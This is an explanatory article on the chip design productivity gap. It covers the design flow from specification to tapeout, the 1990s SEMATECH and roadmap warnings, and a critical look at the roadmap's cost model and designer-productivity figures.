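# The chip design productivity gap, and why better design tools produced bigger chips instead of shorter schedules

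## How is a chip designed, and how are size, effort and schedule related?

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon containing transistors (microscopic electrical switches) and the metal wiring between them. Chip design is the work of deciding what the circuit should do and producing the drawings a factory needs to make it. *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (Palma, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2022) attributes about half of the industry's research and development spending to design, and says one chip can take hundreds of specialist engineers years to design.

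Modern chips have too many transistors to draw by hand. AMD's MI455X, an AI processor, has 320 billion (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, *The EDA Primer*, 2026). Engineers describe a circuit in code, and electronic design automation (EDA) software, which they use to design and check chips, fills in most of the detail. EDA has improved enormously since the 1990s, when the industry began to warn that chip design was falling behind manufacturing. But better software doesn't necessarily shorten a project, because a company can instead use the gain to design a larger or better chip, or to work with a smaller team.

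### From specification to tapeout

A project begins with a specification, in which product managers, architects and customers agree on what the chip must do and set targets for its power consumption, performance and silicon area (PPA), the measures engineers use to judge a design. The team also picks a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as 5 nm. A newer node generally fits more transistors into the same area, but it brings more rules about how designers may arrange them, which raise the cost of design. Architects then divide the chip into blocks, give each block an area budget and simulate alternatives, such as different amounts of on-chip memory. Planners use past projects to judge which features are too ambitious for the time allowed, and Wong and colleagues warn that a year's delay can make a product fail in a fast-growing market.

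Design engineers next write the register-transfer level (RTL) description, usually in a language called SystemVerilog. RTL looks like program code. It specifies how data move between registers (tiny memories) on each tick of the chip's clock, and what logic acts on the data along the way. Engineers write only part of it from scratch. The rest comes from IP (intellectual property) blocks, which are existing circuits that a team reuses or licenses, such as a processor core from Arm or a controller for a standard memory connection. Wong and colleagues estimate that in most systems-on-chip, which combine processors, memory and interfaces, only 20 to 30% of the RTL is custom. Teams buy in such blocks to limit design time and effort, according to *VeriLoC* (2025), a paper on predicting design quality from code.

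Verification is the check, before tapeout, that the design does what its specification says. Verification engineers build a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated copy of the RTL and compares the outputs with those of a reference model. They define which inputs are legal, and the software generates millions of random combinations within those bounds. Running all the tests once on a complex chip can take thousands of processor-core hours. For critical properties, engineers also use formal verification, in which software proves that a property holds for every possible input, though the proofs become unmanageable for circuits that process wide streams of data. The team tracks which parts of the code and which scenarios the tests have exercised. The tests reach most of these quickly, but reaching the last tenth can take weeks of targeted work.

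Verification takes more labour than any other step. Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools, surveyed 604 participants for its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) and puts verification at roughly half of project time. Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70% of project effort. Time and effort are different measures and neither figure is exact, but staffing data also suggest that verification takes a large share of the labour. The trade site SemiWiki, reporting on the same series of surveys, notes that people who call themselves design engineers spend about half their time on verification, and that processor projects have about five verification engineers for each designer. Debugging takes 47% of the verification work. Siemens EDA found that demand for verification engineers grew 6.2% a year between 2007 and 2022, while demand for design engineers grew 2.7% a year. Over the whole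 period, demand grew to about two and a half times its 2007 level for verification engineers and one and a half times for design engineers.

The team freezes the RTL when the tests have met their coverage goals and no serious bug remains open. Any later change needs formal approval and fresh verification. While layout proceeds, software teams write firmware and drivers before the chip is finished by loading the RTL onto emulators, large machines that mimic the design at about 50 MHz.

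In the next step, logic synthesis, software does most of the work of converting the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. A gate is a small logic circuit, such as one that outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. The industry counts a gate as four transistors when it measures productivity. The synthesis tool picks gates from a library of ready-drawn cells and tries thousands of combinations to meet the engineers' limits on timing, area and power. On the newest nodes, the library has tens of thousands of cells. A second tool then proves that the netlist and the RTL compute the same thing.

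Layout engineers turn the netlist into geometry. They start with a floorplan, which assigns regions of the chip to the large blocks, and a grid of wires to deliver power. The software then places every cell, builds the network that carries the clock signal, and routes the remaining wires through the layers of metal above the transistors. Each step limits the next. A bad floorplan constrains placement, and *OpenLayout* (2026), a paper on an open platform for this stage, explains that placement in turn determines how much room and timing margin the clock network and the wires will have. So engineers inspect the result, change something and run the tools again, often many times. The tools search for a good layout because computing the best one is intractable, as *Design* (2001) points out. That paper is a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the industry's forecast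 of its technical needs. The process therefore has no natural end, and another week of work may always improve PPA a little.

The last checks before release are called signoff. Software confirms that the drawn circuit matches the netlist, that every signal arrives on time and that the voltage stays high enough across the chip. It also confirms that the layout obeys the factory's rules, which fill more than 1,000 pages at advanced nodes. The design team then sends the finished design to the factory. This step is called tapeout, a term from when the files travelled on magnetic tape.

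These stages only partly run in sequence. *Reasoning Across Scales* (2026), a paper on chip-design education, stresses that an optimisation late in the flow may send engineers back to earlier decisions. A timing failure in the layout can force a change to the RTL, which must then be verified again. A modern project runs dozens of such loops at once.

### Fabrication, first silicon and respins

Palma and colleagues estimate that manufacturing a chip takes 14 to 20 weeks and 400 to 1,400 processing steps, depending on the product. Wong and colleagues give 8 to 12 weeks from tapeout to the first chips, or less for customers who pay for priority, though elsewhere they give 3 to 4 months. By any of these estimates, manufacturing takes months, and better design tools do not shorten it.

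Validation engineers then test the first chips. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes a student version of the whole process, in which testing starts with power, clock and reset and moves on to running software on the subsystems. Firmware can work around some faults. Others require a respin, which means repeating tapeout and fabrication to correct the fault. A small respin changes only some of the metal wiring. A large one goes back through design and verification and usually needs a new set of masks, the stencils the factory uses to print the circuit. One set for an advanced node costs tens of millions of dollars, and the repeated work adds months to the schedule.

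Most projects go through this at least once. In a companion post, Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents who work on custom chips report first-silicon success, meaning the first version was fit for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The sample leans towards processors and AI accelerators, so the rate may be higher for simpler chips. Siemens recruited both samples in the same way, which makes the fall since 2024 harder to dismiss, though a change in the mix of projects could explain some of it.

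Design time is the calendar time from the start of a project to tapeout. Generation time runs from the same start until the chips are in use, so it also includes fabrication, testing and any respins. According to the 2001 roadmap, manufacturing took weeks and was predictable, while design and verification took months or years and were highly uncertain.

### The arithmetic of a project

Design size is the number of gates that a project has to design and verify. Designer productivity is the number of gates designed per engineer per year. Two relations connect them to the schedule:

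effort (in designer-years) = design size ÷ designer productivity

design time ≥ effort ÷ team size

The 2001 roadmap provides a worked case. It assumes a ten-person team, a 12-month design cycle and 1.2 million transistors per designer-year, which at four transistors to a gate is 300,000 gates. Ten people can then design 3 million gates in a year, and that is the size the roadmap gives for the logic of its example chip, meant for a handheld organiser. (A second estimate in the same document is less than a third as high, at 91,000 gates per designer-year, so the example is good for arithmetic and for little else.)

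Design time is at least effort divided by team size, because the team is not at full strength throughout. Siemens EDA, for instance, reports the peak number of engineers on a project. A project that starts with a handful of architects and reaches its peak later must take longer than its effort divided by that peak.

Under the second relation, doubling the number of engineers halves the schedule only if effort stays the same. Brooks's law, a rule of thumb from software management, is that adding people to a late project makes it later. Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* gives the main reason: newcomers take time to become productive, and experienced engineers stop their own work to teach them. Coordination also grows, since ten people form 45 possible pairs and twenty form 190. A larger team therefore lowers productivity in the first relation, which raises effort. Suppose each engineer's output falls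 by a fifth when the team grows from ten to twenty. Productivity drops to 240,000 gates per designer-year, the 3-million-gate chip now needs 12.5 designer-years, and the project takes 7.5 months instead of the six it would take at the original productivity.

Some of the work cannot be divided among more engineers. Adding people does not make a routing run finish sooner, and nobody can sign off a layout while the RTL it implements is still changing.

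People disagree about how much all this limits a manager. Brooks called his own law an "outrageous oversimplification". A 2019 blog post in Communications of the ACM accepts that 36 developers cannot do in a month what three do in a year, but argues that Brooks's law describes bad management, since a competent manager can enlarge a team without chaos. Another post on the same site cites a firmer finding from software engineering, that adding staff does shorten delivery, within limits. Writing and verifying RTL is similar enough to programming for this finding to carry over to chips. The limits are probably tighter, though, because chip projects also involve long tool runs and a handover to a factory that cannot be reversed.

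### What a doubling of productivity can buy

If better tools double productivity in the roadmap's example, from 300,000 to 600,000 gates per designer-year, the 3-million-gate chip needs five designer-years instead of ten. The company then has to decide how to use the other five.

| Use of the gain | Design size | Effort | Team | Design time (at least) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the gain | 3 million gates | 10 designer-years | 10 | 12 months |
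| Half the time | 3 million gates | 5 designer-years | 10 | 6 months |
| Half the team | 3 million gates | 5 designer-years | 5 | 12 months |
| Twice the size | 6 million gates | 10 designer-years | 10 | 12 months |
| A better chip | 3 million gates | 10 designer-years, 5 of them spent on improving PPA | 10 | 12 months |
| More chips | two chips of 3 million gates | 5 designer-years each | 5 each | 12 months |

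Mixtures are possible as well. A chip half as large again, at 4.5 million gates, would take the ten engineers nine months.

The six months in the second row assume that every part of the project speeds up, including the tool runs and the waiting that extra engineers could not shorten. Even then, customers would see a smaller gain, because adding four months in the factory means generation time falls from 16 months to 10, or by 37.5%, before any testing or respin. With the better chip, the improvement doesn't show up in the statistics. The five additional designer-years produce no additional gates, so dividing gates by designer-years gives 300,000 after the improvement, the same as before.

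In all these cases the company chooses the design size, up to the factory's limit, which rises with each process node. The design productivity gap is the difference between the growth in transistors available on a chip and the growth in designer productivity. Wong and colleagues give rough growth rates of 50% a year for chip complexity and 20% for productivity. At those rates, a company that kept pace with complexity would need 25% more designer-years every year.

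## What did the 1990s warning about designer productivity say?

Wong and colleagues' comparison of the two growth rates updates one from about thirty years ago. The earlier comparison came from SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chipmakers set up in 1987, and from the American forerunner of the international roadmap.

### The chart and its sources

An early printing of the productivity gap chart, perhaps the first, is in Spencer and Seitz (1997), *Engines of Progress*, a chapter of a National Research Council book. Under the title "Design productivity crisis", William Spencer of SEMATECH showed one curve for chip complexity, growing at roughly 60% a year, and another for design productivity, growing at about 20%. He called the widening gap the consensus of a group of design experts from industry, government and universities, and mentioned no survey of actual projects. The chart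 is credited to "GWL ETAB Strategic Review, March 1996". ETAB was probably SEMATECH's Executive Technical Advisory Board, but it is unclear who drew the curves. The credit date makes the chart older than 1997, the year later accounts give for the warning.

The more exact pair, 58% and 21%, appears in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997). The rates are in a short paragraph on the state of design, and the roadmap's list of figures has no gap chart. According to that paragraph, the number of transistors on leading-edge chips had been growing 58% a year, while designer productivity "for processors" had historically grown 21%. The number of designers needed was therefore rising 30% a year, roughly 1.58 divided by 1.21. By 2001 the rates had been combined with the chart, which Kahng reprinted in *Design Technology Productivity in the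 DSM Era* (2001), calling the gap "famous".

The curves have different units. The working group defined complexity as transistors on a chip and counted design effort in transistors per person-year. In the version that textbooks reprint, the scales are logic transistors per chip and transistors per staff-month. The height of the gap in any year therefore depends on how the chart lines up the two scales, so Spencer's "considerable gap in 1995" has no definite size. The slopes, however, determine how fast the effort per chip grows, as long as someone has to design the whole chip.

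### Which growth rates?

Spencer's "roughly" 60% and "about" 20% are probably 58% and 21% after rounding. Rounding is a harder explanation for the third pair, 40% for complexity and 20% for productivity, which Foster (2013) gives in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*. Foster dates SEMATECH's alarm to 1997, but both documents printed that year put the growth of complexity near 60%.

Both figures are versions of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a fairly steady interval. Allan, Edenfeld, Joyner and colleagues (2002), in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, put that interval at 1.5 to 2 years, which means growth of 59% a year at the faster pace and 41% at the slower one. An article from NISTEP, the Japanese government's institute for science policy, explains the 58% as a fourfold rise in three years, which is the same as doubling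 every 18 months. The 1997 roadmap gives that rate for memory chips, which are the most repetitive kind of chip to design.

Allan and colleagues, who worked on the 2001 roadmap, also expected growth in transistor counts to slow. They wrote that the number of transistors could double only every three years after 2001 if processor area was to stop growing. That is 26% a year, not far above the 21% for productivity.

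Small differences in these rates matter because they compound. If complexity grows at a rate *c* and productivity at a rate *p*, the effort per chip after *n* years has multiplied by

((1 + *c*) ÷ (1 + *p*))ⁿ

The table applies this to each pair over ten years. The last column gives the time until a project that starts with 100 designers needs 300, assuming it keeps its schedule and has to design every transistor.

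| Rates from | Complexity, per year | Productivity, per year | Complexity after 10 years | Productivity after 10 years | Gap after 10 years | 100 designers become 300 in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spencer | 60% | 20% | 110 times | 6.2 times | 18 times | 3.8 years |
| 1997 roadmap | 58% | 21% | 97 times | 6.7 times | 14 times | 4.1 years |
| Wong and colleagues | 50% | 20% | 58 times | 6.2 times | 9 times | 4.9 years |
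| Foster | 40% | 20% | 29 times | 6.2 times | 5 times | 7.1 years |
| Allan and colleagues' forecast, with 1997 productivity | 26% | 21% | 10 times | 6.7 times | 1.5 times | 27 years |

Rounding the growth rates raises the ten-year gap from 14-fold to 18-fold. Using the slower version of Moore's law, 40% a year, cuts it to 5-fold, and on the 2001 forecast it almost disappears. But even at Foster's rates, a team grows 17% a year and triples in seven years, which postpones the problem by only about three years.

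The upper curve can be roughly checked against actual chips. Spencer said that chips in 1995 had as many as 20 million transistors, and in 2026 AMD's MI455X has 320 billion. That is a 16,000-fold increase in 31 years, or about 37% a year. Growth of 58% a year would have led to some 29 trillion transistors, about 90 times the actual number. The comparison is crude because it uses only two data points, and the AMD product spreads its transistors over 12 logic dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package. Counting a single die would make the growth slower still. Over the long run, 40% was much closer to the actual rate than the rates printed in 1997.

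### What the industry feared

The most direct fear was about team size. The 1997 working group thought that teams of more than 250 to 300 people became inefficient and hard to manage, and noted that large software projects had reported similar limits. If productivity lags and the team cannot grow, a company must accept a longer project or a smaller chip. Spencer expected design costs, team sizes and design times to become major barriers to the industry's growth by the end of the century. The working group agreed that "a crisis is approaching". It also wrote of a "decrease in design productivity", though it estimated on the same page that productivity was growing 21% a year. Presumably it meant a decrease relative to chip size.

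A second fear was that factories would soon offer more transistors than designers could use, leaving empty area on the chip, which engineers call white space. Kahng thought designers would more likely pad chips with memory, which takes almost no design effort per transistor because it repeats one small cell. He cited an estimate by colleagues on the Japanese roadmap that memory would take up 94% of the die by 2014 if design effort held steady and productivity kept growing at the same rate. The international roadmap plotted a similar scenario, according to the list of figures in a chapter that the Semiconductor Industry Association hosts. The figure shows new logic, reused logic and memory on a die of constant size, with productivity growing by an "insufficient" 42% per process node. That is about 12% a year at three years per node, the pace Allan and colleagues expected.

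The third fear was half-empty factories. Intel built its first factory in 1970 for less than $5 million. Spencer expected a new one to cost about $2 billion in 2000, and a year later Kahng put the figure at $5 billion. The owner has to recover that money by selling wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory makes chips. If customers can't design chips that make use of a new process, they have little reason to pay for it, and without their orders the owner can't finance the next factory. Kahng also said that a set of masks for the 130 nm node would cost around $1 million, and that manufacturers processed only 500 wafers with each set on average. That comes to $2,000 a wafer before any design cost. He concluded that in future only valuable chips made in large numbers would be affordable.

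The 2001 roadmap called "fill the fab" the rallying cry for design technology (a "fab" is a chip factory), which suggests that chipmakers wanted better tools to help fill their factories. A company that used a productivity gain to finish the same chip sooner would not help fill the factory unless it also designed more chips, whereas larger chips would fill it directly.

Still, the industry did ask for shorter schedules. The 1997 working group set targets for design cycle times to fall 20% below their 1997 level by 1999, 50% below by 2009 and 55% below by 2012. It also wanted the share of reused design in systems-on-chip to rise from 40% in 1997 to 90% in 2012, and annual productivity growth to rise in steps to 30% above its 1997 rate of 21% by 2012. That last target could mean growth of about 27% a year (21% times 1.3) or 51% (21 plus 30 points), both below the 58% annual growth in chip complexity.

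The targets were hard to reconcile. At 58% growth a year, chips would be about 240 times larger in 2009 than in 1997. Reuse was supposed to rise from 40% to 80% over the same period, which would cut the newly designed share of a chip from 60% to 20%, so the new part would grow about 80 times. Designing that in half the time with the same team would take 160 times the productivity. Productivity growth of 21% a year would give a tenfold increase, and even 51% a year from the start would give only about a 140-fold increase. If complexity kept growing as the working group said, meeting the cycle-time target would require either much larger teams or a breakthrough in tools.

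### What the curves left out

The 30% growth in designers follows from the two curves only if designers have to create every transistor from scratch. They didn't have to, and the roadmap already put reuse at 40%. It isn't clear whether the 21% for productivity counted reused transistors. If it did, the lower curve already included reuse, and the gap was what remained after it. If it didn't, the 1997 figures overstated the work a new chip required. The small share of custom RTL in today's systems-on-chip suggests that reuse has grown considerably since then, and Wong and colleagues add that designers break blocks into smaller elements that they can repeat many times across a chip.

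Kahng's answer to this objection is the best defence of the warning. He agreed that designers could fill a chip with memory and reused logic, but argued that such a chip would not be worth much. Methods that made reuse easier also reduced density and performance. In his view, every known workaround lowered quality, so the gap was real even if every chip was full. The 2001 roadmap similarly defined the gap by the ability to design the available transistors "meaningfully". This makes the claim more plausible but much harder to test, because nobody can tell from a transistor count whether the transistors are meaningful.

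The curves also assume that customers want all the transistors a factory can make. A footnote in the 2001 roadmap quotes a "Law of Observed Functionality", which it calls notorious in consumer electronics and which holds that the number of transistors grows exponentially while the product's usefulness grows only linearly. If that is even roughly right, a company that leaves some of the added transistors unused loses much less than the chart implies.

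Kahng inferred from the two curves that designing a transistor would become exponentially more expensive relative to making one. At constant salaries, a 21% annual rise in productivity lowers the design cost of each transistor by 17% a year. The industry was cutting its manufacturing cost per function by 25 to 30% a year. The ratio of design cost to manufacturing cost therefore does rise, by 10 to 18% a year, but only because design was getting cheaper more slowly than manufacturing.

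The data behind the lower curve were limited. *Design and test* (Howard, 1998), a comment on the 1997 roadmap by a research director at Lucent Technologies, described the metrics for design as "still rudimentary". Lithography had agreed-upon measures of progress, Howard wrote, but many companies were unwilling to share what their designs cost or how long they took. The 21% figure was also for processors, which companies designed with more manual work than most chips, but the working group compared it with the growth of leading-edge products in general.

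### From the 1997 roadmap to 2026

The roadmap became an international document after 1997, and the gap stayed in it. By 2001 the emphasis had moved from headcount to money. That year's design chapter mainly warned that the cost of design was "the greatest threat to continuation of the semiconductor roadmap". It argued that design routinely cost tens of millions of dollars, compared with about one million for masks and test hardware, and that faulty designs led to respins that multiplied the manufacturing cost. Yet the industry invested far more in process technology than in design technology. The chapter called design cost a threat even though it estimated that tool improvements since 1993 had cut the cost of designing its example chip from $342 million to $15 million.

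The 2003 and 2007 editions repeated that message. The 2005 edition called the gap a "design crisis" and credited the 2003 edition with describing it. The 2009 edition credited "previous editions", just as the 2001 chapter had. The sentences that restate the gap in the 2001, 2005 and 2009 editions give no growth rates and add no new measurements.

Researchers who work on design tools kept using the chart. Bahar, Jones and colleagues (2020) printed it as the first figure in *Workshops on Extreme Scale Design Automation (ESDA) Challenges and Opportunities*, a summary of workshops meant to set research priorities for 2025 and beyond. They said the productivity gap "remains a key challenge" and used it to argue for more investment in their field. By then its meaning had shifted a little. In 1997 the gap measured how many designers a company would need, while Bahar and colleagues describe it as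 the distance between what silicon can do and how well the tools exploit it. The original curves covered only the leading edge, but Bahar and colleagues also applied the gap to older processes, above 80 nm, where they thought it and the fixed costs of a design still held back useful products.

In May 2026, Wong and colleagues explained why demand for engineers and tools keeps rising by saying that chip complexity grows 50% a year and designer productivity only 20%. They cited no data for either rate. Their complexity rate is lower than the one in the 1997 roadmap but above the roughly 37% that transistor counts suggest. Their productivity rate is the same one Spencer showed. If productivity had grown 20% a year since 1996, a designer today would produce about 240 times as many transistors as a designer did then.

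## How is chip designer productivity measured, and can the figures be trusted?

Checking a productivity growth rate, such as 20% a year, requires a unit of design work, and there is no obvious one. The main public figures come from a cost model in the design chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which ran from 2001 to 2013. The working group behind that chapter thought the industry invested too little in design technology and used the model to show the value of better tools.

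### The roadmap's cost model

The model adds a labour bill and a tool bill:

labour cost = labour cost per designer-year × design size ÷ designer productivity

tool cost = tool cost per designer-year × design size ÷ designer productivity

Labor and tool costs are both proportional to the effort in designer-years. The working group put salary and overheads at $181,568 per engineer in 1990, rising 5% a year, and tools at $99,301 per engineer, rising 3.9% a year. At those rates, a designer-year in 2001 cost about $462,000, with about $311,000 for the engineer and $151,000 for tools. Later editions adjusted these rates. According to the 2009 edition, pay grew 2% a year from 2002 to 2005 and not at all in 2009, and tool prices stopped growing in 2002.

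Neither formula includes the schedule. Thirty-three designer-years cost the same whether 33 people work for one year or 11 people work for three, so a fall in design cost is not evidence that projects became shorter.

The working group hired the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest to measure designer productivity. The firm measured it in 1990, when designers began to work in RTL, and then calibrated the gain from each major innovation since. The unit is logic gates per designer-year, the number "that an average engineer can fully design in a year". The table gives the series up to 2009. The last column shows one million divided by the productivity figure, which is the number of designer-years needed for a million gates.

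| Year | Innovation | Gain | Gates per designer-year | Designers per million gates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | RTL only | – | 4,000 | 250 |
| 1993 | Automated layout by the design team | 38.9% | 5,550 | 180 |
| 1995 | One engineer takes a block from RTL to layout | 63.6% | 9,090 | 110 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 340% | 40,000 | 25 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 38.9% | 56,000 | 18 |
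| 2001 | Integrated synthesis and layout tools | 63.6% | 91,000 | 11 |
| 2003 | Integrated verification tools | 37.5% | 125,000 | 8 |
| 2005 | Modelling above the RTL level | 60% | 200,000 | 5 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 200% | 600,000 | 1.7 |
| 2009 | Many identical processor cores | 100% | 1,200,000 | 0.8 |

Productivity rises 300-fold over these 19 years, or about 35% a year. Transistor counts grew roughly 37% a year between 1995 and 2026. If both numbers were right and measured comparable things, there would hardly be a productivity gap.

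### What the $342 million means

In 2001 the roadmap's example chip for a handheld organiser had 3 million logic gates. Designing it would take about 33 designer-years at 91,000 gates per designer-year, or 750 at the 1990 figure of 4,000. At $462,000 per designer-year, the totals are $15.2 million and $346 million. The published totals are about 1% lower, at $15,066,373 and $342,417,579. Divided by 33 and 750, both work out to $456,557 per designer-year, so the working group evidently rounded to 33 designer-years and used a slightly lower cost per designer-year.

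The arithmetic holds up, but the difference of $327 million is not money that better tools saved, because nobody would have started this project at 1990 productivity. It would have taken 750 people for a year, or ten people for 75 years, and the 1997 working group thought teams became unmanageable at 250 to 300 people. A company with $15 million to spend would have designed a smaller chip of 132,000 gates, since that budget covers 33 designer-years at 4,000 gates each.

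If the company would otherwise have designed that 132,000-gate chip, it still gains at least $14.4 million, the saving from designing the same chip with 2001 tools in about a year and a half of one designer's time. It gains at most $327 million, and only if a 3-million-gate chip was worth $342 million to it. A middle case is a company that would have spent $15.1 million at any level of productivity and designed as many gates as the money bought. Each 1% fall in the cost of a gate is then worth about 1% of $15.1 million to it. Over a 23-fold fall, these gains add up to 15.1 × ln(22.7), or about $47 million, a seventh of the apparent saving.

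The working group concluded that without further innovation either design cost would become prohibitive or designs would have "less valuable content". But its headline comparison always assumed the same chip with and without the innovations. Kahng, Lee and Li, in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (2016), report the 2013 version, which also covered software. In that version, designing the example chip cost $45.4 million in 2013. Without any innovation after 2000, it would have cost $1 billion in 2013 and $70 billion by 2028, which no company would pay to design one consumer chip.

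### Does the series hold together?

The percentages in the table were probably calculated from somebody's round estimates of headcount, not measured. The last column lists the designers needed for a million gates, and down to 2005 the figures are 250, 180, 110, 25, 18, 11, 8 and 5. The run from 25 to 11 repeats the run from 250 to 110 at a tenth of the size, which is why gains of 38.9% and 63.6% both appear twice. A survey of real projects would be unlikely to find that automated layout in 1993 and large-block reuse in 1999 raised productivity by the same amount to a tenth of a percentage point. The estimates may still be good ones from people who knew the industry, but they are too rough to justify percentages that precise.

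After 2001, the series' historical figures also look like old forecasts. The 2001 roadmap forecast 125,000 gates for 2003 and 200,000 for 2005, and every later edition lists exactly those values. Later editions also list as history, unchanged, the 2003 edition's forecast of 600,000 for 2007 and the 2005 edition's forecast of 1.2 million for 2009. In 2001 the working group expected the 2003 gain to come from an "intelligent testbench", a tool that would divide up the verification work and run it automatically. By 2005 it had moved the tool's expected arrival to 2011, and the 2011 edition moved it again, to 2012. The 37.5% gain for 2003 stayed in the table, credited to a different verification tool. The replacement may have delivered the same gain, but there is no sign that anyone measured it.

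The growth rates in the text are also unreliable. The 2001 edition gave 32.8% a year, which agrees with its table. The 2003, 2005, 2007 and 2009 editions all gave 39.6%, although each covered a longer period than the last. Their tables imply 30%, 30%, 34% and 35%. At 39.6% a year, productivity in 2009 would have been nearly twice the 1.2 million gates in the table. The mistake may have come from the 2003 table, which forecast a 150-fold rise by 2007. That rise works out to almost exactly 39.6% a year over 15 years, but the period was 17 years. The 2011 edition gave 31.2%, which matches its table.

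The cost estimates have similar problems. The next table shows the example chip in each edition. Effort is the number of gates divided by that edition's productivity, and the last two columns compare the cost without innovations to the cost with them.

| Edition | Logic gates | Effort, designer-years | Hardware design cost | Cost without innovations | Ratio as published | Ratio from the productivity table |
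| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 3.0 million | 33 | $15.1 million | $342 million | 23 | 23 |
| 2003 | 4.9 million | 39 | $20.1 million | $630 million | 31 | 31 |
| 2005 | 6.5 million | 33 | almost $20 million | $900 million | 45 | 50 |
| 2007 | 17.0 million | 28 | almost $15.5 million | $900 million | 58 | 150 |
| 2009 | 31.6 million | 26 | $15.7 million | $1,800 million | 115 | 300 |
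| 2011 | 48.9 million | 41 | $25.7 million | $7,708 million | 300 | 300 |

The 2007 edition repeats the 2005 figure of $900 million, though the chip had grown from 6.5 million to 17 million gates. Its table implies about $2.3 billion. For 2009, the ratio should be 300, or 150 if the comparison removes only the innovations up to 2007, as the text says it does. The published figures give a ratio of 115.

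The table's effort figures are calculated by dividing the roadmap's forecast chip size for this type of product by productivity from the Gartner/Dataquest series. The example chip grows 16-fold while effort stays between 26 and 41 designer-years, but this isn't evidence that companies put their productivity gains into larger chips.

The model's software cost estimates also depend on assumptions. Between the 2009 and 2011 editions, the software cost of the example chip fell from $29.6 million to $14.1 million, even though the chip became 55% larger. The cost fell because the working group added a line to the table for a software simulation of the chip, which lets programmers start before the silicon exists, and assumed that it raised software productivity fourfold.

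The most serious challenge comes from the working group's Japanese counterpart, which estimated productivity for 1999 at 360,000 gates per designer-year for new logic and 720,000 for reused logic, against Gartner/Dataquest's 56,000. At 360,000 gates per designer-year, the 2001 chip would take about eight designer-years and cost under $4 million. At the roadmap's growth rate, productivity would take six or seven years to rise from the lower estimate for new logic to the higher one. In a footnote, the 2003 edition attributes the difference to market segments, the amount of customisation, the type of circuit and the design method. That is plausible, but if productivity varies sixfold between kinds of chip, an industry average can rise just because the mix of chips has changed.

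The two estimates also disagree about reuse. In the Japanese figures, a designer handles reused gates twice as fast as new ones, so building a chip entirely from reused blocks would double productivity. Gartner/Dataquest attributed a 4.4-fold gain to the reuse of small blocks alone. Both can be right about the same industry only if the two groups counted reuse differently.

The 2001 edition's other figure, 300,000 gates per designer-year, appears in a table of requirements and seems to be a target, the output per designer that a ten-person team needs to finish the example chip in 12 months. The 2003 edition's figure in the same row, 475,000 gates, similarly fits its 4.9-million-gate chip. That would explain why both are more than three times as high as the Gartner/Dataquest series.

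### What counts as a designed gate?

Gates per designer-year is not a good measure of productivity because gates differ too much in how much work they take. The transistors that take the least design work are also the easiest to add in large numbers.

Memory is the clearest example of how transistor counts can overstate design work. A standard on-chip memory cell uses six transistors to store one bit, so one megabyte takes about 50 million. Adding a megabyte to the 2001 example chip, which has 12 million logic transistors, would raise its transistor count about fivefold, but the designers would do little more than run a program that generates the memory array. Gartner/Dataquest avoided this problem by counting only logic gates. The 1997 roadmap based the upper curve of the gap on growth in all the transistors on a chip, including memory.

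The Gartner/Dataquest series counts copied cores because they are logic. A team that designs a processor core of one million gates and places 16 copies on a chip reports 16 million gates. It must still connect the copies and verify that they work together, but it has designed the core only once. The doubling in 2009 came from designs that surround a main processor with many identical cores.

Reused blocks have the same effect. Reuse can raise productivity in the series only if the series counts the reused block's gates but not the hours spent designing it, perhaps at another company. If a quarter of a chip's logic is new, which is in the range Wong and colleagues give for custom RTL, productivity over the whole chip looks four times as high as productivity on the new part.

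Reuse and copying explain a large part of the 300-fold rise. The three reuse entries multiply to a factor of about 18, and identical cores roughly double that to 37. The other innovations together give a factor of 8, or about 12% a year. From 1990 to 1995, before the series included reuse, productivity grew 18% a year. That is close to the 21% in the 1997 roadmap, which suggests that the roadmap figure left out most reuse, although that figure was for processors and this series is for a consumer chip.

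Whether the inflation is a fault depends on how the figure is used. A manager estimating how many engineers a 50-million-gate chip will need should count every gate, because reuse saves labour that the company would otherwise pay for. Reused gates should be left out when measuring how fast engineers can create new circuitry. The roadmap's 35% a year is closer to the first measure, and it mostly reflects how companies learned to reuse circuitry instead of designing it.

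### Adjusting for complexity

Numetrics, a California company that sold benchmarking services to chipmakers, tried to replace the transistor with a better unit of design output. Its paper *Measuring IC and ASIC Design Productivity* (2000) begins by comparing two 100,000-transistor chips, one 95% analog and the other 95% digital. Analog circuits handle continuous signals, and engineers design them largely by hand, so the analog chip usually takes much more effort. Counting transistors therefore makes the analog team look less productive even if it worked better.

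The company then plotted effort in person-weeks against transistor count for a set of real projects. Transistor count explained only 10.5% of the variation in effort (R² = 0.105). Numetrics called this "virtually zero correlation", which is too strong, because the relation is weak but statistically significant (P = 0.008). The white paper doesn't give the number of projects, but if the P-value comes from the usual significance test for a correlation, there were about 65.

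The alternative starts from the features of a chip that affect effort, such as circuit type, timing constraints, density, architecture, firmware and the amount of reuse. Numetrics weighted these features and combined them into a number of "normalized transistors". Productivity is normalized transistors per person-week. With this unit, R² rose to 0.52.

The adjustment can reverse the ranking of two teams. Suppose each team spends 500 person-weeks. The first designs a chip with 4 million transistors of new logic and 16 million of memory, and the second designs a chip with 10 million transistors of new logic. The first team made 40,000 transistors per person-week and the second made 20,000. If a memory transistor counts for a twentieth of a logic transistor, the first team's output falls to 9,600 while the second's stays at 20,000. The weight is invented for this example because Numetrics keeps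 its own weights secret.

Numetrics' measure also partly accounts for quality. Its inputs include timing constraints and density, so a team that spends its time making a chip faster or smaller produces more normalized transistors, although that work adds nothing to its gates per designer-year.

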